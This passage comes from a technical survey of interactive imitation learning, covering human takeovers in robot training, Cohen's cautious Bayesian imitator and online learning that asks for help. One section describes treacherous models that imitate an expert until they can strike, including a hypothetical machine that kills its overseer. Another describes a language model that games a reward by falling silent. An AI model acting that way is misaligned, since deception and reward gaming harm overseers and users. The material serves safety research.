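After three rounds, Sirius produced the best learner on all four tasks, two simulated and two real. Liu and colleagues report that it beat earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots, where they ran 32 trials per method. Treating any of the special classes as ordinary robot steps made the learner worse. Success peaked when corrections had half the total weight, and giving them more weight probably left too little variety in the rest of the data.

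Takeovers were also a good guide to which data to keep. Liu and colleagues limited the memory to 500 runs, about 15% of the data on one task and 30% on the other, and discarded the runs with the fewest takeover steps first. The learner did at least as well as it did with all the data. Four other rules, such as discarding the oldest runs, did worse than keeping everything. Each task had only one operator, however, so the results may depend on that person's habits.

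### Expert Intervention Learning: silence as approval

IWR and Sirius treat any robot action that the expert doesn't interrupt as something to imitate. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues present Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), in which they assume only that such an action was good enough, even if the expert would have chosen another. For example, a car can drive a little left of where the expert would drive without needing correction.

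EIL learns a score *Q*(*s*, *a*), where higher is worse, and the learner takes the action with the lowest score. A threshold *B*, set to 0 in the experiments, separates good enough from bad. The training adds up three losses:

- For a step that the expert tolerated, the loss is max(0, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *B*).
- For a step shortly before a takeover, it is max(0, *B* − *Q*(*s*, *a*)).
- For a corrective step, it is the sum over all other actions *a*′ of max(0, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*′)), multiplied by a constant λ.

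With *B* = 0, a tolerated action that scores 0.3 adds 0.3 to the loss, and one that scores −0.3 adds nothing. If the expert's correction scores 0.2 and the two alternatives score −0.1 and 0.5, the correction adds 0.3λ, because the first alternative's score is 0.3 lower, and lower scores are better. As written, the formulas also allow a useless solution in which every score equals *B* and every loss is zero, so a program needs to require some margin between the scores of good and bad actions.

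The designer chooses how much of the run before a takeover counts as bad. The first part of the expert's driving can also count as bad, because the expert may take over in a position the learner should avoid, even if the expert's actions there are right. EIL uses these labels to teach the learner to avoid the edge of the road, whereas HG-DAgger only teaches it how to return to the middle.

Like DAgger, EIL has a no-regret guarantee, but the guarantee covers the loss calculated from the labels, so it doesn't protect against wrong labels. In simulated and real driving tests, EIL learned from scratch to avoid collisions using a few hundred steps, or about a minute, of expert control.

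*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) bases its labels on the assumption that the expert never interferes while the robot is in the good-enough region, takes over as soon as it leaves, and steers it back. If a distracted expert stops a dangerous pass in only three of ten runs, the same action gets seven labels of "good enough" and three of "bad". With the usual margin, the total loss is then lowest if the learner scores the pass as good. More data from the same expert would only reinforce this error.

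### MILE: modelling the decision to step in

Silence can also mean that stepping in wasn't worth the effort. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, give the example of a robot hand moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. A person is more likely to take over if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, although the robot's movement is the same. Their model gives the probability of a takeover as

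Φ(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − E[*Q*(*s*, *a*′)] − *c*).

Here *Q* measures how good an action is, *a* is what the person would do, and *a*′ is what the person expects the robot to do. E averages over these expectations, *c* is the effort of stepping in, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose that *c* is 1 and the person's action is worth 2.0. If the expected robot action is worth 0.5 because the jar is glass, the probability that the person steps in is Φ(0.5), or 69%. If it is worth 1.6 because the jar is plastic, the probability is Φ(−0.6), or 27%.

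Nobody gives the program these values. MILE assumes that people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability, so a difference in *Q* equals a difference in the logarithms of those probabilities. The learner's own policy stands in for the person's choices, and a second network learns what the person expects of the robot. The training loss is

*J* = λ*J*₁ + (1 − λ)*J*₂, with λ = 0.5.

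*J*₁ is the cross-entropy between the predicted and actual decisions to take over, and it uses every step, including the silent ones, where the person didn't take over. *J*₂ is the negative log-probability of the person's corrective actions. A silent step therefore only lowers the likelihood of policies under which the person should have stepped in, without training the learner to copy the robot.

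In four simulated tasks, MILE did best or tied for best after 15 runs. But the simulated people used MILE's own model to decide when to take over, which gave MILE an advantage over the other methods. The evidence from real people is more useful. A robot that had to fit a block through a tight hole reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while the other methods tested, including IWR and Sirius, hardly improved. In a study with ten participants, MILE's model predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network did, and better than always predicting no takeover.

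Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model uses only the current state and assumes that people predict the robot's behaviour accurately. The model does not fit someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover.

### When people really take over

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, November 2026) tested these assumptions on recorded human behaviour. Eight people, all familiar with controlling robots, supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. They controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 training runs. For each task, the researchers trained a reference policy that estimates how far any state is from success.

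The robot's latest action was about as good just before takeovers as at other times. Progress over the previous steps differed much more. People took over when the robot had stalled or lost ground. The researchers modeled this by giving takeovers one probability when progress over a recent window was below a threshold and another when it was above. They tested the model on data they had not used to fit it.

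| Prediction of takeovers | Predicted takeovers that were real | Real takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| At random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| From the quality of the latest action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| From recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Even the best model, the progress model, got more than four in five predictions wrong, so much of what makes people step in remains unexplained. Still, six learning methods ranked in the same order with simulated people who followed this model as with four real people. Simulated people who reacted to poor actions produced a different order and favoured HG-DAgger. This is a reason for caution about experiments, such as the tests of AIM, that use a rule based on action differences to decide when the expert steps in.

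The corrections were far from ideal. After a typical corrective action, the goal was 3.16 times as many steps away as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for people's complete demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended farther from the goal than it started. Caution may explain part of the gap, because any slow movement scores poorly on this measure and a person rescuing a robot has reason to move slowly. The interface also didn't let people turn the robot's hand, only move it and open or close it.

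People also didn't always follow the same plan as the robot. A person might grasp an object from the left while the learner was getting good at grasping it from the right. Training on such a correction can make the learner worse even if both grasps work.

The study is less informative about dangerous situations, because a simulated arm breaks nothing when it gets stuck, so people could wait before taking over. In a car heading for a wall, a supervisor who waited for a lack of progress would take over too late.

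### Reaction time as distance

Even an attentive operator takes time to react. Liu and colleagues observed that their operator took over an average of 2 seconds, or about 15 robot actions, after the robot began to go wrong. Sirius therefore gives no weight to the 15 steps before a takeover. If the operator took 4 seconds instead, half of the faulty steps would stay in the data as ordinary robot behaviour, and the learner would imitate them.

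At a robot arm's speed, a 2-second delay may cause a failed grasp. The next table shows how far a car travels during the same delay, plus the distance it needs to stop when braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Travelled in 2 s | Braking | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 20 m | 6 m | 26 m, or 2.6 s |
| 72 km/h | 40 m | 25 m | 65 m, or 3.3 s |
| 108 km/h | 60 m | 56 m | 116 m, or 3.9 s |

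A gate that predicts trouble one second ahead, like the SafeDAgger variant in the racing simulator, would therefore call the expert too late at all three speeds. The comparison is rough because the 2 seconds come from one operator who was already watching a robot arm, and they include the time to notice the problem, which an alarm might shorten. But a driver who is reading also has to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel. If that took 5 seconds, a car at 108 km/h would travel 150 metres before it began to brake and would need 206 metres in all to stop. Robot gating has to predict trouble earlier than a system whose expert is already watching.

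### Learning from late takeovers

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (October 2026), Zhu, Meger and Dudek measured how delayed takeovers affect the learner. They trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size that differed in how late a program had taken over. Between the shortest and longest delays, the learner's reward fell from 4,165 to 3,343, and its rate of failures that ended the run roughly tripled. Late corrections show the robot how to avoid an immediate hazard, but not how to keep from approaching one.

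In the driving simulations, human supervisors were sometimes late to take over, even though nothing encouraged them to delay. Sometimes they failed to react in time, and sometimes they saw a small mistake and waited to see whether the car would recover. Some took over too late to prevent the crash.

In Learning from Delayed Interventions, a method by Zhu and colleagues, the supervisor rates afterwards how late each takeover was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that was no longer avoidable. The method then compares short stretches of driving. If a stretch led to a takeover at level 3, the method treats it as worse than a stretch without a takeover whose supervisor was at level 3 or below. It draws no conclusion if the supervisor of the second stretch was less attentive than that of the first, so the absence of a takeover counts for less when the supervisor was slow to react.

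A cost function *c* learns from these comparisons. The probability that stretch *i* was worse than stretch *j* is

exp(Σ*c*ᵢ) / (exp(Σ*c*ᵢ) + exp(Σ*c*ⱼ)),

where each sum runs over the steps of a stretch. If the costs add up to 3 and 1, the probability is 88%. Training raises this probability for the stretch that led to the takeover, without anyone having to say which of its steps was at fault. A second loss adds random noise to expert actions and trains *c* to predict the size of the noise, which keeps the costs realistic. Finally, the learner minimises

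*c*(*s*, π(*s*))² + ‖π(*s*) − *a*\*‖²,

using the first term in all states and the second only where an expert action *a*\* exists. The table gives the share of test drives that ended in a crash, off the road or on its wrong side.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| EIL, silence only | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| Learning from Delayed Interventions | 34% | 24% | 40% |

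The researchers used only half of the original EIL idea. They marked steps outside the 30-step window before each takeover as good, but didn't mark the steps inside it as bad, because many of those were harmless and marking them all as bad had worked poorly. The comparison is therefore unfair to EIL as a whole, but it tests fairly directly the assumption that an expert who doesn't take over approves of what the learner is doing. On the highway, the learner drove fast and crashed every time. On the other two roads, it did no worse than HG-DAgger, so the harm from this assumption depends on the task.

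The new method relies on supervisors to report their delay honestly. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the supervisors' answers with the delay the supervisors had been asked to aim for, the highway figure rose from 34% to 58%, which was still better than the alternatives. The highway result also took more than 2,200 takeovers, so a method meant to prevent crashes and near-crashes involved many of them.

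### Q-OIL: corrections as hints

Since people's corrections are often poor, Teegavarapu and colleagues use them as hints about what to try. With their reinforcement learning method, Q-OIL, the robot learns from a reward for success as well as from a person. Q-OIL adds a bonus to the reward for every step the person controlled, so the robot explores similar actions and keeps them only if they lead to success.

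The bonus could easily backfire. Value spreads backwards from step to step, as it does in ThriftyDAgger and AIM, so with a bonus of 0.5 and a discount of 0.99, a step ten before the takeover would gain about 0.45. The robot would learn to value the mistakes that made the person step in. Q-OIL avoids this with two value estimates, which train towards these targets:

- task estimate: *r* + γ*Q*ₜₐₛₖ(next step)
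- optimistic estimate: *r* + *b* + γ*Q*ₜₐₛₖ(next step), with *b* = 0 unless the person was in control

Here *r* is the task reward and γ is the discount factor. The robot follows the optimistic estimate, but neither estimate passes the bonus back to earlier steps. A small imitation term also moves the robot's behaviour closer to the corrections. As takeovers become rarer, fewer steps have a bonus, and the two estimates converge.

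On real robots, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percentage points higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. In one task, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. With Q-OIL, it succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts after 17 takeovers in training. With the same reinforcement learning but no bonus, it never succeeded, despite 36 takeovers. The advantage depends on imperfect help, since HG-DAgger was competitive in simulations with a perfect expert. Q-OIL also requires the robot to explore, so it suits tasks where a failed attempt has minor consequences.

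### Relabelling the robot's own past runs

Most data from a takeover design show the robot acting alone. Li, Della Santina and Kober (November 2026) found in *Old Experience, New Lessons* that imitating these actions can be worse than ignoring them. They took a diffusion policy that learns only from human corrections and added the robot's steps to its training data, weighted as in IWR or Sirius. Success rates fell on all five simulated tasks when the robot continued to collect data. On an assembly task, the rate fell from 94% to 65% with IWR and 62% with Sirius.

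This seems to contradict Mandlekar and colleagues, who found that the robot's steps helped. But Mandlekar and colleagues trained for three rounds from a weak start, where an anchor is useful. Li and colleagues trained for 250 further rounds from a more capable policy, so old mistakes had more time to accumulate. Their simulated teacher also checked the robot less often as training went on, to imitate a person who grows more trusting. As a result, the teacher had not checked many of the later actions that went without a takeover.

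The SeRA method keeps the old observations but replaces the old actions. Later versions of the learner, which have been trained on more corrections, each propose an action for the same observation. If at least ten versions are available and the variance of their proposals is below a threshold, the latest version's proposal becomes the new label. The versions may agree on a wrong action, so the learner doesn't have to match the label exactly. Any action is acceptable if it is no farther from the new label than the old action was. For example, if the old action was a movement 2 cm to the right and the new label is 1 cm to the left, any movement within 3 cm of the label is acceptable.

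Both precautions mattered on the assembly task, where SeRA trained on a fixed dataset succeeded 99% of the time. Removing the agreement check reduced this to 10%, and using nearly exact labels reduced it to 36%. Li and colleagues also compared methods on a real robot that picked two tomatoes from a plant and put them in a bowl, giving each method the same human corrections and 14 hours of training. SeRA succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 8 for corrections alone. A version without relabelling succeeded in 12. This version also used corrections too short to fill a whole planned sequence of actions, which the original method had discarded, so about half of the gain came from this extra human data.

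## A Bayesian imitator that asks when its models disagree

The gates described so far depend on thresholds tuned or calibrated on earlier runs, and none has a proof that serious accidents will stay rare. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that has such a proof, though the proof rests on strong assumptions. Their imitator is a mathematical construction for the case without resets, and the expert can act at any step. The expert's behaviour may be partly random, and both the expert and the surroundings may respond to the whole history of the run.

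### How it decides who acts

The imitator works from a list of models of the expert, which can be countably infinite. Given any history of actions and observations, each model π assigns a probability to every action. Each model starts with a positive prior weight *w*(π), and the prior weights sum to 1.

As the expert acts, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the models that predicted those actions best. After a history *h*, a model's posterior weight is proportional to

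*w*(π) × ∏ π(*a*ₖ | *h*ₖ),

where *a*ₖ is the action at step *k* and *h*ₖ is the history before it. The product covers only the steps at which the expert acted. The imitator's own actions carry no information about the expert, so they leave the weights unchanged.

At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks the models by posterior weight.
2. It keeps every model whose weight is at least α times the total weight of the models ranked at or above it, itself included.
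3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities add up to 1 or less, and with the leftover probability the expert chooses the action and carries it out.

The leftover is the query probability,

θ = 1 − Σₐ min π(*a* | *h*),

where the minimum is over the kept models. Each query is therefore a takeover that lasts one step.

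Suppose a car comes up behind a parked van, and the expert might brake or steer round it. The imitator has three models, with posterior weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and α is 0.1.

| Model | Weight | Needed to stay | Kept? | Brake | Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.070 | yes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.095 | yes | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.100 | no | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The imitator takes each action with the lower of its probabilities under A and B. It brakes with probability 0.6, steers with probability 0.1, and leaves the decision to the expert with the remaining probability of 0.3.

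Now suppose the expert gets the decision and steers. Multiplying each weight by the model's probability for steering gives 0.07, 0.10 and 0.04, or 0.33, 0.48 and 0.19 after rescaling. Model C now has enough weight to join the set. If the same situation comes up again, the minima are 0.2 and 0.1, and the query probability is 0.7, more than double what it was before the expert's surprising action.

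This uses the coin toss from DAgger, but with odds that depend on how much the models disagree. Randomness in the expert's behaviour doesn't count as disagreement. If A and B both gave braking and steering a probability of 0.5, the minima would add up to 1 and the expert would not have to act. The imitator would brake half the time and steer half the time, as the expert does. Ensemble gates often fail to distinguish the expert's randomness from disagreement between models, as the experiments with forked paths showed.

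### Why the minimum makes it safe

The safety argument needs one condition, that the set of kept models includes the true one, whose probabilities are those of the actual expert. Let *d* be the expert's probability of some action and *i* the lowest probability among the kept models. Since the true model is one of them, *i* can't be greater than *d*. The action can happen because the imitator takes it, with probability *i*, or because the expert acts and takes it, with probability θ*d*. Together,

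*i* + θ*d* ≤ (1 + θ)*d*.

So no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the expert in control throughout. If B is the true model in the example, the car brakes with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78, which is exactly 1.3 times the expert's 0.6. It steers with probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.22, below the expert's 0.4. If the expert would never take an action, *d* is zero and the combined system never takes it either.

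These factors multiply over a run. If the query probability is 1% at each of 100 steps, any course of events is at most 1.01¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7) times as likely as it would be under the expert. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance under the expert would therefore have a chance of at most about 2.7 in a million. The limit is loose when θ is high. If θ is 1, the expert always acts, so the probabilities don't change, but the formula still allows them to double at each step.

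### The five theorems

The argument leaves two questions open: whether the true model stays in the set, and whether the expert ever gets to do less. Cohen and colleagues answer them with five theorems. Let *w*\* be the prior weight of the true model, |*A*| the number of possible actions, and *E* the event that the true model stays in the set for the whole run. Several of the bounds contain the same constant,

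*s* = |*A*| α⁻³ (24/*w*\* + 12).

1. The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most *s*.
2. The probability of *E* is at least 1 − α/*w*\*.
3. Given *E*, add up the differences between the imitator's own action probabilities and the expert's at each step, and cube the total. The expected sum of these cubes over all time is at most *s*/(1 − α/*w*\*).
4. Given *E*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what happens in *t* steps with the imitator and what would happen with the expert alone is at most *s*^(1/3) *t*^(2/3) / (1 − α/*w*\*)² − log(1 − α/*w*\*).
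5. If an event has probability *p* under the expert, the probability that it happens within *t* steps with the imitator, and that *E* holds, is at most *t*²*s* / (log(*t*²*s*/27*p*) − 3 log log(1 + (*t*²*s*/27*p*)^(1/3)))³.

Theorems 3 and 4 require α to be smaller than *w*\*.

Theorem 1 uses cubes because standard results limit the squared errors of a Bayesian learner on the data it sees, and this imitator sees an expert action only with probability θ. That probability adds the third factor. Because the sum of cubes is finite, the query probability must shrink towards zero, but the number of takeovers can still grow without limit. If θ were 1/√*t* at step *t*, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the expert would act about 200 times in the first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 times in the first million.

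The proof of Theorem 2 tracks the inverse of the true model's posterior weight. It starts at 1/*w*\* and its expected value never increases, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/*w*\*. If *w*\* is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the imitator would drop the true model with probability at most one in a thousand.

The other theorems are valuable because of Theorems 1 and 2, since an imitator could match the expert perfectly by always calling the expert, or need no expert time by never calling.

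Theorem 4 allows the total divergence to keep growing, but the divergence per step goes to zero. Because of its direction, the divergence is large when the imitator causes events that the expert would not, and smaller when the imitator doesn't do something the expert might have done.

Theorem 5 comes closest to a guarantee against accidents, and unlike earlier theory it doesn't assume a limit on how bad an accident can be. But its bound is weak. In a tiny problem with two actions, a true model with a prior weight of ½, and α at 0.01, *s* is 120 million. Over 100 steps, the bound is then above 1, and so vacuous, unless the expert's own probability of the event is below about 10⁻⁴⁶⁰⁰. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for things the expert would never do. The bound is weak because Theorem 1 limits queries only on average, and a rare disaster might happen in exactly those runs where queries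 went on unusually long.

### A test with three fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues also ran the imitator on a small invented problem. The expert works for a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation, she answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Her answers are partly random because clients like variety. For each client and question, the probability of a yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With twelve client-question pairs, there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models.

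A client quits once some other combination of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star quits the first time a recommended restaurant lacks one.

With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the expert acted in an average of 487 of 32,768 steps (1.5%) over 20 runs, and no client ever quit. The 1.5% somewhat understates how much the imitator relied on the expert, because in five out of eight steps no client needed anything and all the models agreed on doing nothing. The expert handled about 4% of the actual recommendations. Although no client quit in these 20 runs, the imitator could still lose a client in up to about 14% of runs. The experiment also had no ordinary imitator for comparison.

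The rule was still cautious after 1,000 steps of a test run. The leading model gave a certain combination of answers for the second client a probability of 0.222, and a rival model gave it 0.111. The rival had only about one four-millionth of the leader's weight, but α was so small that the rival was still in the set, so the imitator used 0.111.

The formal bound on queries is of no use here. There are 17 possible actions, counting doing nothing, and with equal prior weights,

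*s* = 17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁵⁰.

The sum of θ³ over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 in any case, so Theorem 1 rules nothing out until the run has lasted more than 10⁵⁰ steps. For this problem, all the evidence that the expert can rest therefore comes from the experiment. Theorem 2 gives a much stronger guarantee, that the chance of ever dropping the true model is at most about five in a billion.

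### What the theorems assume

#### The true model must be on the list

The assumption that the list contains the true model is called realizability. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic in many settings, because a computer model of a person never fits exactly. If the list lacks the true model, the models on it may all make the same wrong prediction. For example, they might all treat a flashing amber light like a green one, while the expert slows down. The query probability at flashing amber lights would then be zero, so the expert would never get to act there and show the imitator its mistake. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that the imitator would still be safe if the closest model on the list rarely caused accidents, but they didn't prove it.

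A designer can make realizability more plausible by using a longer list. At the extreme, the list contains every computer program that predicts actions, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight. The list then includes a model of any expert whose behaviour a program can reproduce. The imitator also avoids the paradox of a program that has to contain a model of itself, because it can be bigger than the expert it models.

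#### Somebody has to choose α

A longer list of models lowers the prior weight of the true model. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below that weight, but they have no general method for estimating the weight. If the shortest program for the expert is 1,000 bits long, its weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹. With α a thousand times smaller than that, the bound in Theorem 1 exceeds 10¹²⁰⁰.

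Because α has to shrink along with *w*\*, the bound grows with the fourth power of 1/*w*\*. If the true model starts out ten times less likely, the bound becomes 10,000 times larger. The errors of an ordinary Bayesian predictor, which averages over all its models, grow only with the logarithm of 1/*w*\*. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better proof could reduce the bound's dependence on *w*\*.

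One partial remedy is to let the expert act alone for a while and use the resulting posterior as the new prior. If each action ruled out half of the remaining weight, 20 actions would make the true model about a million times more likely. This works badly if the wrong models differ from the expert only after this period, each at a different step.

#### The calculation must be feasible

The restaurant problem was manageable because the weights for its 12 probabilities could be updated separately. No computer could do the calculation with all programs on the list. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues later called the imitator intractable in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), and said that how to approximate it in practice was an open question. They thought an ensemble of networks might be a step towards such an approximation, but were reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is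 possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important alternative. No such argument was given for the ensembles of two to ten networks in the robot experiments.

#### It must not matter who acts

Theorems 4 and 5 also require the expert and the surroundings to be "fair", meaning that they react to what happens and not to who chose the action. A client who leaves after learning that a program wrote the emails violates this condition, even if the expert would have sent the same emails.

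The theory assumes that an expert who gets control for a single step acts exactly as he or she would have after driving all along. Human takeover violates this assumption too, because a real driver needs time to take over and so acts differently depending on who was in control a moment ago. The imitator's takeovers also last one step and come at random, which is the kind of switching that Kelly and colleagues warned about. An office worker who answers questions by email fits the theory much better than a safety driver does.

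### Models that imitate until they can do harm

AI safety researchers took an interest in the imitator because of a worry known as the inner alignment problem. A list of all programs includes some that pursue goals of their own. Such a program could predict the expert perfectly for as long as necessary, then predict something harmful when acting on that prediction would serve its goal. A learner that follows its single most probable model would do the harm if that model were such a program.

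Cohen's 2021 blog post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, presents the imitator as an answer to that problem. Suppose the set contains the true model and 999 treacherous ones, and all 999 start predicting the same harmful action with certainty. The true model gives that action a probability of zero, so its minimum probability across the models is zero. The treacherous models give every other action a probability of zero, so those minimums are zero too, and the expert is certain to act. The expert then takes some other action, which rules out all 999 treacherous models. Even if takeovers have become very rare by then, one still occurs when these models predict the harmful action.

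#### How many takeovers it would cost

A commenter on the post pointed out that treacherous models need not all strike at the same step. If a million of them each strike at a different step, the expert must take over a million times. The number of takeovers could therefore grow in proportion to 1/*w*\*, and the commenter guessed that a realistic *w*\* would be smaller than 2 to the power of minus 100 trillion.

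Cohen agreed about the worst case and acknowledged that his proven bound was even worse, but he considered the example far-fetched. He argued that early in a run, each action by the expert would eliminate a large share of the wrong models, so the number of takeovers would at first grow only with the logarithm of 1/*w*\*. After that, the number would depend on how much weight the treacherous models have compared with the true one.

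Vanessa Kosoy, who had earlier proposed a related method for reinforcement learning, sketched an algorithm that makes this precise for a deterministic expert with two possible actions. Let ε be an upper limit on the total prior weight of treacherous models and δ a lower limit on the weight of the true one. The learner acts alone if one action leads the other in support by more than ε, or if every remaining model agrees. Otherwise it calls the expert. A treacherous minority can never produce that lead alone. At first each call removes about half of the remaining weight, and later each removes at least one model with a weight of δ or more, so the number of calls is on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε at 0.001 and δ at one in a million, that is about a thousand calls instead of a million.

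The disagreement then shifted to the size of ε/δ. The critic thought the shortest treacherous program might well be 100 bits shorter than the shortest honest one, which would make the ratio about 10³⁰, too large for any expert to handle. Cohen guessed that the honest program would be shorter, because a treacherous one has to compute both what the expert would do and when to deviate from it. The critic replied that a program can be shorter than its own parts, since a short program can generate a long one and run it, and a treacherous program might generate its model of the expert that way. Nobody in the discussion had a way to settle which program is shorter, and whether the design is feasible even in theory depends on the answer.

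The two also disagreed about when treacherous models would strike. Cohen argued that a model with a goal would choose the best moment for that goal and would gain nothing by helping to exhaust the expert for other models' benefit. Many would therefore strike together, and one takeover would remove them all. The critic expected capable models to avoid crowded moments, since the expert was sure to act then. But a model that strikes alone also causes a disagreement, which triggers a takeover. As long as the true model stays in the set, the timing therefore affects how much of the expert's time is needed, not whether harm occurs. It could affect harm if the operators get tired of the calls and raise α.

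#### What happens if α is too large

Koen Holtman worked out an example of that danger in the same discussion. In his example, the expert keeps a hammer at hand to smash the machine if it misbehaves. The machine considers 10 billion models with equal prior weight, and all but the true one pursue goals of their own. Each false model predicts correct behaviour until the expert is distracted, and then predicts the action that kills the expert.

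Until that moment the models make the same predictions, so their weights stay equal. With α at 10⁻⁴, the set can hold only 10,000 of them, and the true model has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. The treacherous models in the set agree with each other, so the machine doesn't query the expert and kills them. With α at 10⁻¹¹, the set includes all 10 billion models, so the true model's disagreement triggers a query and the expert gets to act.

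Theorem 2 is consistent with both outcomes. In the first, α/*w*\* is a million, so the theorem guarantees nothing. In the second, it is 0.1, so the true model stays in the set with probability at least 90%. Holtman accepted that the design solves the problem when α is small enough. He also noticed that in the first case the dead expert no longer does anything, so later queries would favour models that predict inaction. The imitator would then match an expert whose policy had, in effect, been to get killed.

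#### Whether it carries over to neural networks

Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", at first thought the paper assumed the problem away by treating the learner as a perfect Bayesian. He changed his mind once he understood that Bayesian updating stood for the training process, which chooses among models that may themselves be treacherous. But he still thought most of the danger lay in how real training differs from Bayesian updating. Training a neural network finds one model that fits, usually one that is easy to find, and does not keep track of all the plausible alternatives. Networks trained in the same way also tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps more so as they get larger.

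Kosoy was more hopeful and suggested training many networks from different starting points, or training a network to make the opposite prediction and checking how much harder that was. Cohen's claim covered only ideal Bayesian reasoning, and he agreed that an ensemble of networks could have correlated errors.

Even in an ideal version, the minimum rule controls only the actions that the imitator outputs. Kosoy pointed out that running a treacherous program could have physical side effects on the computer, and that the program might attack through those instead of through its predictions.

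Cohen still regards imitation as one of the safer ways to build advanced AI. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, including one about deceptive models. Even if their replies are right, a faithful imitator could still be dangerous if it acquired far more power than any person has had. The theorems compare the imitator with what the expert would do in the same situation, and nobody knows what a person would do with that power.

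### Restraining a more capable system

Another reader of Cohen's post objected that an imitator can't do much better than its expert, so developers would have a strong incentive to build something else. Cohen's 2024 paper with Bengio addresses this problem by using the imitator to restrain a system that maximises a reward.

Developers of language models already do something similar. They train the model to earn a reward, with a penalty for differing from a base model that only imitates human text. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats. If the base model would take an action with probability *b*, the penalty for always taking it is log(1/*b*) nats.

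A good Bayesian imitator never quite rules anything out. Suppose the true model has a weight of 0.99 and gives some harmful action a probability of zero, while a rival with a weight of 0.01 gives it a probability of one. Their weighted average is 0.01, so a reward-seeking system can take the action with a penalty of 4.6 nats. Cohen and colleagues proved that this kind of loophole opens whenever something simple and unprecedented happens, and that more training data closes it only extremely slowly. The minimum rule gives the harmful action a probability of zero, so the penalty for taking it is infinite. More generally, as long as the true model is in the set, the imitator's probabilities are never higher than the expert's, so the penalty is at least as strict as one based on the expert's real behaviour.

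An experiment showed the weakness in practice. A language model, Mixtral, played both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and further training rewarded the teacher when the student's replies sounded positive. The teacher had a budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20, it learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. It used most of its nats at the start, and continuing the silence then took few more. Another language model compared the conversations and rated the untrained teacher's as better 89% of the time.

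Even the 10-nat teachers often fell silent. Ten nats allow behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly answer students with silence even that often. The base model had apparently overestimated the probability of a simple behaviour that people hardly ever show, and the reward-seeking system exploited the error.

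The experiment tested only the ordinary base model, because there is no practical version of the cautious one. A system restrained by the cautious imitator would also sometimes have to stop and call the expert, because when the kept models disagree completely, every action has an infinite penalty and none is permitted.

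## How many requests for help a safety guarantee needs

The Bayesian imitator is safe only if its list contains the true model of the expert, and its proven limit on requests for help was useless even in a problem with three clients. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) replaces the weighted models with distances between situations. Its learner also has a single unbroken run of *T* steps. At each step, the learner receives an input, such as a set of sensor readings, and either acts or asks the expert, whose action then takes effect. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair, such as a crashed vehicle or a serious medical error.

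### Why a low average risk is not enough

Standard theory for programs that learn while acting adds up the payoffs of all the steps. It counts an algorithm as successful if the average shortfall per step goes to zero as runs get longer. Plaut and colleagues instead define the payoff μ of a step as the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through the whole run is then the product

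μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Suppose an algorithm's risk per step is 1/√*T* over *T* steps. Over 10,000 steps, that is 1% per step, and the chance of surviving is 0.99¹⁰᾿⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁴. Over a million steps, the risk per step falls to 0.1%, which would count as progress under the standard theory, but the chance of surviving falls to about 10⁻⁴³⁵. To keep the total risk at 1% over a million steps, the average risk per step has to be about one in 100 million.

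The learner's regret is the logarithm of the expert's product minus the logarithm of the learner's product. The aim is for total regret to go to zero across runs of increasing planned length *T*, even though risk can only accumulate within each run. The designer sets the algorithm's parameters for the planned *T*, and a longer run leaves room for more requests.

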